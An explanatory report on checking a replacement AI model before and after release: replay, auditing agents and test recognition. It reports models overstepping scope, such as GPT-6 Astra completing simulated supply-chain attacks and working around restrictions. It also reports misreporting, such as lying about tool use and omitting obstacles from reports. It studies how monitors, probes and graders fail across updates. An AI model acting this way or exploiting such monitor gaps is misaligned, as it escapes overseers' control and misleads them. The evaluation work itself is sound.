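Suppose that 5% of updates do real harm, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The chance that an update is harmful, given that a tester is uneasy, is then:

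(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 = 14%

Good test scores should reduce this figure only if the tests could have detected the fault. If harmful updates of this kind pass about as often as harmless ones, passing is hardly evidence that an update is harmless, however many tests there are. This is why OpenAI's long list of good results deserved less weight than it got.

Still, on these assumptions, testers would raise doubts about 22 out of 100 updates, and 19 of those 22 would be harmless. If every doubt blocked a release, the bank would hold back many good updates, including some that fix faults hurting customers now, and managers would probably learn to ignore the testers. Investigating a doubt costs much less than blocking a release. If an investigation costs $10,000 and always finds any fault, investigating every doubt would save money on average if a harmful release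 would cost more than about $73,000.

An unexplained doubt should therefore delay a release for a short, fixed time while someone tries to turn it into a question that others can answer. The tester supplies the replies that seemed wrong and describes the problem as precisely as they can. If the problem is flattery, for example, colleagues read 40 pairs of replies, one from each version, and choose the more flattering reply in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. If the two versions were equally flattering, colleagues would pick the candidate 27 or more times only about 2% of the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the release can go ahead unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify a longer search.

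Agreement among testers is much stronger evidence than one tester's opinion. On the same figures, if three testers independently become uneasy, the estimated chance of harm rises from 5% to 59%. Testers who talk to each other first aren't independent, so each should write down a view before hearing anyone else's.

### Structured hands-on testing

The bank's best testers are the staff who know the current model well, because they will notice anything unfamiliar. Each should work through the same scenarios with both versions, without being told which is which, then look further into anything odd. The scenarios should include long conversations and ordinary ones, since teams tend to test difficult requests. The team then writes a test item for each surprise that matters, so the test suite is better for the next replacement.

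Longer internal use can reveal problems that a testing session misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw failures that none of the release tests had captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The bank could have its own staff test the candidate model with invented complaints for a few weeks.

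People can't read enough conversations to find rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who holds 200 conversations has an 82% chance of never seeing it, while the bank's customers would encounter it 20 times a day. Testers also write differently from real complainants, because they are calmer and know the bank's rules.

### Replaying past conversations

Real conversations avoid some of these problems. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to put them to a model before its release, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

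1. Take a random sample of the incumbent's recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each known or newly found kind, and count how often it occurs. This count is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

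The researchers tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the live rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, a set of deliberately difficult past prompts that it uses in launch decisions, got 7 right, about as many as chance would. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

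Replay was less impressive when little had changed. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to the previous model's, and replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its best and worst results both concern "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But for GPT-5.4 the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Finding one fairly common fault in retrospect is also thin evidence that the search would find others.

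To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any mismatch between the forecasts and the live rates then had to come from differences between the replay set-up and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank can likewise replay both the incumbent and the candidate and compare the two replays. A difference between the bank's test environment and its live service would then affect both models, so much of its effect should cancel out.

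The bank shouldn't rely on its provider to do this, because the OpenAI study left out business accounts and traffic through the programming interface, which is how the bank's customers reach the model. The bank can use its own logs if its privacy rules allow it. It would need to replace names and account numbers with realistic invented ones, since obvious blanks could change how the model replies. It should also use recent conversations, because Williams and colleagues found that typical rates often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models. Changes to system prompts during those periods may explain some of this variation.

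One day's traffic of 20,000 conversations would have an 86% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The search must still flag the example as a fault. The method is unsuitable for very rare events at any practical scale, and OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

The method could also miss some common faults. It generates only one new reply per conversation, and the incumbent wrote all the earlier ones. If a candidate tends to grow more flattering over ten exchanges, the test won't reveal it, and the candidate may copy the incumbent's restraint from the earlier replies. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Old conversations also can't show what customers will ask once they discover that the new model can do more.

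Tools make replay harder, because a candidate that can send emails or change records must not do so during a test. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. For 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, they gave this imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked the added information and access, the figure was 11.6%.

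Outsiders without private logs can get part of the benefit from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present this as a way for governments and independent researchers to examine models under realistic conditions. It is a useful start for a regulator, but 64% accuracy isn't enough to justify approving or rejecting a release.

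### Automated searches for differences

An auditing agent is a language model instructed to investigate another model. Unlike replay, it can follow up a suspicious reply. To compare two versions, the bank would give the agent a broad brief, such as "find ways in which this assistant could mislead a customer", and let it hold several hundred conversations with each. A second model, which would not be told which version produced each transcript, would score the transcripts for traits such as honesty, flattery and overreach. Staff would then read the worst transcripts and repeat the most worrying conversations with both versions to check whether the difference is real.

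Developers already use simulated users in a narrower way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing conversations about mental health with simulated users who react to each reply, because some problems emerge only over a long exchange. OpenAI designs these users to be adversarial, so the rates from such tests don't apply to real customers. The rates an auditing agent finds don't apply to them either. An auditing agent also tends to explore what its brief suggests, and it may miss a fault it shares with the model it is investigating.

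A language model can also describe how two sets of replies differ. The bank collects both versions' replies to the same 400 messages and gives half of the pairs to the describing model, which suggests perhaps 20 differences, such as "the candidate apologises before checking the facts". Another model then reads the other 200 pairs with the labels removed and, for each suggestion, picks the reply that fits it better. If a suggestion is wrong, this model should pick the candidate's reply about 100 times. Because the bank is testing 20 suggestions at once, it should accept one only if the count reaches about 121, which keeps the risk of any false finding near 5%.

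This method would have suited the GPT-4o update, which changed the tone of many conversations. It is poor at finding rare faults, because 200 pairs will probably contain no example of something that happens once in 1,000. Differences in length and layout are also likely to obscure more important ones unless the instructions exclude them. Staff still have to judge whether each difference is good or bad. For example, more apologies might please the bank's customers or might amount to an admission of liability.

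Some faults will get through anyway, so the search has to continue after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown faults from users' responses. A customer who writes "that isn't what I asked you to do" gives the bank something to investigate. Flattery is harder to find this way because people rarely complain about it.

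### Comparing the models' internal states

Model diffing compares what two models represent internally. One common form, the crosscoder, learns a single list of features, or recurring patterns, that describes both models at once. Researchers run the same texts through both, record the internal activations (the numbers each model computes along the way), and train the crosscoder to rebuild them:

old activation ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(old)

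new activation ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(new)

Here x is a piece of text, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in it, and dᵢ(old) and dᵢ(new) are the directions that represent the feature inside the old and new models. If dᵢ(old) is almost zero and dᵢ(new) is large, the feature seems to exist only in the new model. Researchers then read the texts in which the feature is strongest, guess what it stands for, and strengthen it artificially to see whether the model's replies change as expected.

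A crosscoder could in principle reveal a tendency that no prompt has yet brought out, but a feature that looks new can be an artefact. Training penalises the crosscoder for using too many features, which can shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model that does represent it. A real internal difference may also have no effect on behaviour. The method works most naturally on a model and its fine-tuned version, which share most of their structure. It needs the weights of both models, so a customer who rents a model can't use it. For now it seems better suited to explaining a difference that someone has noticed than to showing that no differences exist.

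### When the candidate recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves during a test as it does in service. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the share of test items that the model recognises as tests, a is its rate of misbehaviour on those items, and b is its rate on the rest. Suppose both versions misbehave in 1% of cases they recognise as tests and 10% of other cases. If the incumbent recognises 20% of the items and the candidate recognises 80%, their measured rates are 8.2% and 2.8%. The candidate appears to misbehave about a third as often, although both would misbehave equally often with customers they never mistake for testers. The same problem affects tests of a single model, but in a comparison it tends to favour the newer model, which may well be better at spotting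 tests.

To measure how noticeably tests differ from real use, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
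| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The detector often relied on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions. Its figures show only that a model can tell a test from real use when asked, and the model may never think about this otherwise. A model's reasoning gives more direct evidence, but it may leave out what the model noticed. On the tests for scheming, the reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 27% of cases, and the model may also have recognized the test in some of the other 73%. Dropping the items on which a model mentions a test therefore doesn't solve the problem.

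The bank should use a detector to classify both versions' transcripts. If the provider shows the reasoning, the bank should also check how often each version mentions testing. If the candidate mentions it much more often, its better scores on written tests are weak evidence, and the bank should give more weight to the replayed conversations. Replay doesn't help with rare and dangerous situations, because past conversations hardly contain them, and evaluators most need artificial tests for those situations.

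### Two successors and their authorised scope

In September 2026, evaluators reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, put both through simulated security exercises before Astra's release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did. No real system was at risk, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, were off. OpenAI's own tests, which also ran without its outer safeguards, favoured Astra:

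| Test | Evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated attack outside the exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |

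OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the graders judged Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI reports is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so they may have seen less evidence of misbehaviour.

Both sets of results can be correct, because they measure different things. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol's lower figure may partly reflect weaker ability. But AISI also reported more unauthorised activity by Astra in general, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it didn't train Astra for that test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid familiar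 kinds of overreach without learning to stay within limits in general. OpenAI cautions that the zero result is limited evidence about other tasks.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, a new habit that also changed what AISI's test measured. The simulation automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the reply had never affected them. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. This could have raised or lowered the figures.

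*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the software-security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out unfavourable outside findings that its system card included. A customer who read only the announcement would have seen one side of the disagreement. The office-work test, which favours Astra, is closest to what the bank's assistant does. AISI's result matters much more to a company that uses the model for security work.

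Less public evidence is available about OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement reproduced in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it told users about the work it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) cites newspaper reports that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than earlier versions on key safety measures and misrepresented its actions more often.

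In her quoted remarks, Jain says only that the model fell short of a standard, not that it was worse than its predecessor. The claim of a decline depends on the newspaper's account of what she told it, and neither source gives figures. Some coverage conflated the decision with an incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI said a different model was responsible, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

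Jain also said that GPT-6.1 showed less "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that developers have to balance persistence against staying within scope. A model that keeps trying after an obstacle will sometimes keep trying after a refusal, so a suite that only rewards finished tasks will favour a candidate that oversteps. The bank should pair each test in which the assistant should persist with one in which it should stop and ask.

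OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes the company's system card, which says that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. Zvi concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be true, but the scores can't establish it. If GPT-6.2 recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, equal scores would hide worse behaviour in ordinary use, though it may recognise tests without behaving any differently.

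## Rechecking monitors and automatic graders on the new model

After release, the bank relies on monitors to catch problems that its earlier testing and searching missed, but it tuned those monitors on the incumbent. Its test scores also depend on an automatic grader, a language model that marks other models' answers, and staff have checked that grader only on the incumbent's answers. The bank therefore has to test the monitors and the grader on the candidate too.

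### How a probe depends on one model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand activations for every token. To build an activation probe, a developer runs a few thousand labelled messages, some harmful and some harmless, through the model and records the activations at one layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe scores each new message with a weighted sum:

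s(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

Here hᵢ(x) is the i-th activation for message x, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The developer then sets a threshold T, for example so that 1% of harmless messages score T or higher.

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and a company can run one on every message. Google has added probes to its live Gemini services, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The bank rents its model and can't see the activations, so in this example the provider runs the bank's probe and returns a score with each reply.

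The probe's weights suit only the model the developer fitted them on. Nothing in training gives the 1,204th activation a fixed meaning, so a new model may use it for something else. If the new model's list of activations has a different length, the calculation fails visibly, but if the length is the same, the probe keeps running and its scores may be worthless. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose lists have the same length, and the probes did no better than chance. Successive versions of one model usually have more in common, so the loss of accuracy varies.

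### Which updates damage a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways and measured how well each probe still separated its two groups. With four kinds of monitor, six layers and five training samples, this gave 2,520 cases. In the table, LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter, and QLoRA trains the adapter on a model compressed to 4 bits.

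| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that compression mostly preserves a model's activations because it aims to keep the outputs the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint and can change them. The 2,520 cases are variations on two models and a handful of adapters, and almost exactly the same cases failed with separate and merged adapters, so the percentages are not the odds that a given company's probe will fail.

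The type of monitor mattered as well:

| What the probe looks for | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse, among harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

Part of the weakness of the personal-data probes may come from the choice of updates, since two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the model handles personal data. The last column gives a different order. Probes for high-stakes situations look fairly sturdy by AUROC but lost the most detection at the strict setting that a busy review team would use. (Duan built that test from artificial templates, so its exact figures may not carry over to real messages.)

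The information that the probes need usually survives an update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests a repair called realignment, which needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled messages through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
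3. For each live message, multiply the new activations by A and give the result to the old probe.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Personal-data probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method needs activations from both models, so someone has to record the old model's activations before the provider shuts it down.

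### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

AUROC measures how often harmful messages score higher than harmless ones, and it does not depend on the threshold. In this invented example, a probe flags any message that scores 6 or more. One update raises every score by 3, and another lowers them all by 3.

| Message | Incumbent | After a rise of 3 | After a fall of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 1 | 4 | −2 |
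| Harmless B | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Harmless C | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless D | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless E | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Harmful F | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Harmful G | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Harmful H | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The messages' ranking by score never changes. The harmful message scores higher in 14 of the 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, so AUROC stays at 14/15, or 0.93. But the share of harmless messages flagged goes from 20% to 60% or to zero.

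Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and scored the same prompts on the updated model. In the worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to one that follows instructions, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. None of the 18 main cases had a larger change in AUROC, and none met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

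Most of the damage was in a first group, where the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. These cases mainly compare raw models with their instruction-following versions, a change that a customer like the bank would not make. The second group is closer to the bank's situation because most of its updates start from a model that already follows instructions. In that group, the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

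Small movements matter because a 1% threshold sits far out in the tail of the scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the flag rate is the area of the curve above T:

flag rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. On that curve, a threshold that 1% of harmless scores exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless scores exceed it. A rise of 1.3 standard deviations brings the rate to about 15%. Shire and Kim found that, in 90% of the 63 cases in their second group, changes in the mean and spread of harmless scores accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5. The same was true in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved appreciably.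 The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the change but cannot forecast it.

Updates meant to improve safety may cause the largest shifts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the probe's false-positive rate rose to around 1.5 times its target after general fine-tuning and to at least ten times its target after safety fine-tuning. Shire and Kim suspect that safety training moves harmless messages towards the region that the probe treats as harmful, but they did only one set of training runs.

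Shire and Kim also found smaller falls in AUROC after fine-tuning than Duan did, with a median of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. The studies differ in models, data and type of monitor, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap. A deployer should allow for both kinds of failure.

### What the shift does to the bank

The bank's probe flags 1% of the 20,000 harmless messages it checks each day, or 200, and the bank's reviewers can handle 300. If the rate rose to 15.12%, the probe would flag about 3,000. Shire and Kim measured a smaller rise, by a factor of 2.25, when the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B replaced that of Llama 3 8B. Even that rise would produce 450 flags a day, 50% more than the reviewers can handle.

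In the Mistral case, the probe also caught more harmful prompts after the update, 79% instead of 40%. The bank could still be worse off. Suppose it receives 20 harmful messages a day. Before the update, the probe flags 8 of them and reviewers see all 8. After the update, it flags 16, but reviewers who pick 300 of the 3,000 flags at random see only one or two. As an emergency measure, reviewers could read the highest-scoring flags first. Because the ranking is intact, they would probably see about 7 or 8 again.

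The bank can find the problem before release by scoring stored harmless messages on the candidate model and counting how many reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested this count on the first group of updates, at every layer they examined. It identified 94% of the cases where the flag rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified 2% of them. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

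A monitor's false-alarm rate can stay fairly stable on ordinary messages but rise sharply on unusual ones. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the rate on typical harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous set off the probe more than twice as often. The bank gets many messages like that, such as "someone has stolen my login", and should count them separately.

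### Re-setting the threshold

Realignment doesn't reliably solve this problem. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix. Ridge regression, which fits each old activation as a weighted sum of the new ones, left the flag rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, which included public updates and their own fine-tunes. A matrix limited to rotations and reflections left it that far off in 13 of the 27. A likely reason is that a matrix fitted to be accurate on average can still be wrong for the few extreme scores that determine a 1% threshold.

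Choosing a new threshold is simpler and worked better. Someone scores the stored harmless messages on the new model and sets T so that 1% of them reach it. In all nine cases in the first group, this returned the average flag rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch as many harmful prompts as before. In the Mistral case, it caught 35% of them, compared with 40% before the update.

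The stored messages have to resemble the bank's real traffic. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless cases in one of 20 subject areas. In other areas they typically flagged 7%, and in the worst twentieth of pairings of areas they flagged at least 26%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% of those in a separate test set. Neither study changed the model, so a threshold can miss its target even without a replacement.

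The bank also needs enough harmless messages. Suppose it sets T just above the highest of n harmless scores. If the true flag rate at that point were 5%, the chance of seeing no flags among n independent messages would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the same minimum for a 5% target. For a 1% target, the calculation gives 299. Fifty rewordings of one complaint count as roughly one message, since they tend to score alike.

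Those minimums are too small to be reliable in practice. With 1,000 messages and a 1% target, T is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The bank would then get between 96 and 342 flags a day, which could still overwhelm the reviewers. With 5,000 messages, the range narrows to 148–259 flags a day.

Staff should also confirm that the stored messages are harmless. Shire and Kim tested using unscreened live traffic instead, setting the threshold to keep the share of flagged messages constant across the update. This worked only while the share of harmful messages stayed the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

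### When the flags stop

In one of Shire and Kim's cases, the probe's scores fell when version 0.2 replaced Mistral's first instruction-following 7B model. The false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of what it had been, and detection fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. At the bank, false alarms would fall from 200 a day to 11, and if it received 20 harmful messages a day, the probe would catch about 7 instead of 15. Reviewers would probably notice a surge in flags, but with so few they might well conclude that the new model is an improvement. This was the only case of its kind among the 18, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

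The bank's probe checks customers' messages, and customers don't change their behaviour overnight because the bank has changed models. If flags fall suddenly on the day of the switch, the probe is probably missing cases, so the bank should have an alarm for too few flags as well as for too many. A fall is weaker evidence of a fault in a monitor that checks the model's replies, because the new model may behave better. The bank can tell which explanation is right only by testing the monitor on cases that people have already labelled harmful.

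A probe can remain confident when its verdicts are wrong, so its confidence is no substitute for rechecking it on the new model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from a model's internal representations, then added artificial noise to those representations. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers had confidence above 0.8 in 72% of their wrong verdicts. Such a classifier's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the two classes, and the noise moved many cases to the wrong side without bringing them closer to the boundary.

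The paper does not show that ordinary updates cause such a collapse. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and the noise may also be much larger than they report. The abstract describes a rotation of about 1°, but the paper's formula for random noise adds an error of typical size 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. Together these errors come to 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which rotates a vector of length 1 by roughly 30°. The finding about confidence does not depend on the size of the noise, and it means that a dashboard of average confidence is a poor way to detect such a collapse.

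### Probes designed to move between models

Bakker and Louizos, at Qualcomm, tried to avoid the dependence on one model's activations. They chose a few hundred fixed texts, called anchors, and described each message by how similar the model's internal representation of it is to the representation of each anchor:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

This is like giving a location by its distances from known landmarks instead of its coordinates on a particular map. Models of any size produce a list of k angles, so the same probe works on all of them. To prepare a new model, someone runs the anchors through it once, without labels.

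On average, probes moved in this way kept at least 85% of their performance, measured as AUROC above 0.5. The 85% figure comes from the safety task, in which probes predicted whether another classifier would judge a reply unsafe. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 for a probe on its own model and 0.864 after a move. In a separate test, anchor-based probes held up better than ordinary ones after LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning.

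The averages cover six models from three developers. The safety probes were less dependable on models from other developers. On a dataset of real conversations, AUROC was 0.88 for OLMo 3 7B but 0.73 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for gpt-oss-20b. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem fell to 0.52 on gpt-oss-20b. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. Losses were also larger when the researchers measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate. Portable probes could save the bank a lot of labelling, but it would still need to set a threshold on each new model and test detection with known harmful messages. It would also need the provider to compute the angles from every layer.

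### Monitors that read text or stated reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's replies rather than its activations still depends on how the model writes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tuned a monitor based on text similarity until it raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, called Luna and Sol. With new task templates and source formats, the false alarm rates diverged, to 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The strict threshold also cut the number of real cases the monitor caught on Luna from 11 of 19 to 1. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the new false alarms.

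Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They can catch a bad intention before any harm occurs, provided the model writes it down. The chance of catching a case is roughly:

detection = (share of cases where the reasoning shows the problem) × (share of those that the monitor recognises)

If the incumbent's reasoning reveals misbehaviour in 60% of the cases where it occurs, and the monitor detects 90% of those, the monitor catches 54% of all cases. If the candidate's reasoning reveals it in only 30% of cases, the same monitor catches 27%. Flags would halve even if the candidate misbehaved just as often, so it would appear to behave better. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable shows that readable reasoning can be lost between versions.

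To measure the loss, evaluators need cases where the model's actions show that it misbehaved, such as by opening a file without permission. They can then calculate the share of these cases in which each version's reasoning reveals the misbehavior. If the share has fallen, tuning the monitor will recover little, and the deployer has to rely more on checks of what the model does. A provider that shows customers only a summary of the reasoning can cause the same loss by changing how it writes the summary.

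### When the grader is unchanged

Even if the bank keeps the same grader, the scores can mislead because the answers have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader that loses agreement with human markers as the cases it scores change. A new model could easily cause this drift. If it writes longer replies, a grader that favours length will give it higher marks for that alone.

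A grader may also favour models from its own family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites work by Dawei Li and colleagues on how a relationship between the grader and the model that wrote an answer can bias the result. If the bank's grader and candidate model come from one provider and the incumbent comes from another, this bias would favour the candidate.

To check for either problem, people mark a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose they pass 90% of each model's answers, while the grader passes 91% of the incumbent's and 94% of the candidate's. The grader then gives the candidate an unearned three-point advantage, which is larger than the candidate's two-point lead in the bank's original comparison. If the grader and the people disagree on 8% of answers, the sample needs about 700 answers from each model to distinguish a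 three-point difference from chance. A grader from a third model family reduces the risk of family bias but may still favor longer answers.

### When the grader itself is upgraded

Graders are language models too, and providers retire them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can change when the grader is replaced, even if the answers stay the same. They also found that newer graders weren't reliably better. Accuracy did not robustly improve from one release of MiniMax's M2 series to the next.

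Zhang and Yang examined three upgrades in detail, using several hundred machine-learning research proposals with known flaws. They distinguish three kinds of change, which need different remedies:

| What changes | How it looks | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores shift by a similar amount and the order mostly holds | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, more lenient by a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scale |
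| Order | Some answers change places | Gemma 3 to 4, stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old grader |
| Resolution | Most answers get the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, which gave 93% of proposals one score | Don't use the new grader for this task |

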